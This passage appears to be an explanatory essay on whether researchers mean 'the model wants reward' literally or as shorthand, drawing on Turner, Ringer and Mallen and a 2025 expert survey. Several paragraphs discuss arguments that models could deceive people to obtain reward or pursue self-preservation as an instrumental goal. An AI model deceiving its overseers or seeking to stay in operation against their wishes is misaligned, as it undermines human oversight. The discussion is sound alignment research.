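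We can't tell what a model wants just from what it writes about reward. A model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do X" may want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. It may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how people write about AI.

### Mistakes, shorthand and real disagreement

People with quite different beliefs can say "the model wants reward". One reader told Turner that they said such things all the time, and meant only that a model does what would make an untampered reward function give a higher value. The reader asked what they could say instead of this shorthand that would be as quick and natural.

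Ringer writes that most alignment researchers who talk this way are using shorthand, but admits to having misunderstood how reinforcement learning works and assumed that models would do whatever they could to get more reward. Ringer suggests restating an argument without the word "reward" and checking whether it is still convincing. The argument that models will deceive people to get reward then becomes two separate arguments. One is that people may unknowingly reinforce deceptive answers and so make them more common, which doesn't require the model to have a goal. The other is that training may produce a model with a goal of its own that deception serves.

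Turner and Mallen can agree on every step of how training updates a model and still disagree about whether capable models will come to seek reward. They disagree about which of several possible goals models tend to learn from training, so clearer wording won't settle the dispute.

Researchers' predictions are a better guide than their vocabulary to whether they mean "chase" literally. Suppose they were asked what happens next to the model whose eight answers are all boxed, all wrong and all score 0.2. Someone who takes the word literally should expect the model to start working on correctness, while someone who uses it as shorthand will say that these answers provide no signal for changing it. Neither prediction would show what the person thinks about reward-seeking in much more capable models.

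Published arguments can't show how common the mistake is, because the people who write about a confusion have mostly noticed it and may misjudge what others believe. Under Turner's post, one reader felt that nobody really thinks AI will care about literal reward. Another replied that AI caring about literal reward seemed quite plausible to them, and that they had never understood why so many clever people ruled it out.

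Surveys of experts come closer, but they have mostly asked about other things. In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about ideas from AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation. Many experts evidently don't follow the safety literature, but knowing the term isn't a reliable sign of whether someone understands policy gradients.

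The prediction about researchers under time pressure still needs a timed test. Essays and textbooks can't replace one, because their writers could take as long as they liked to choose their words.
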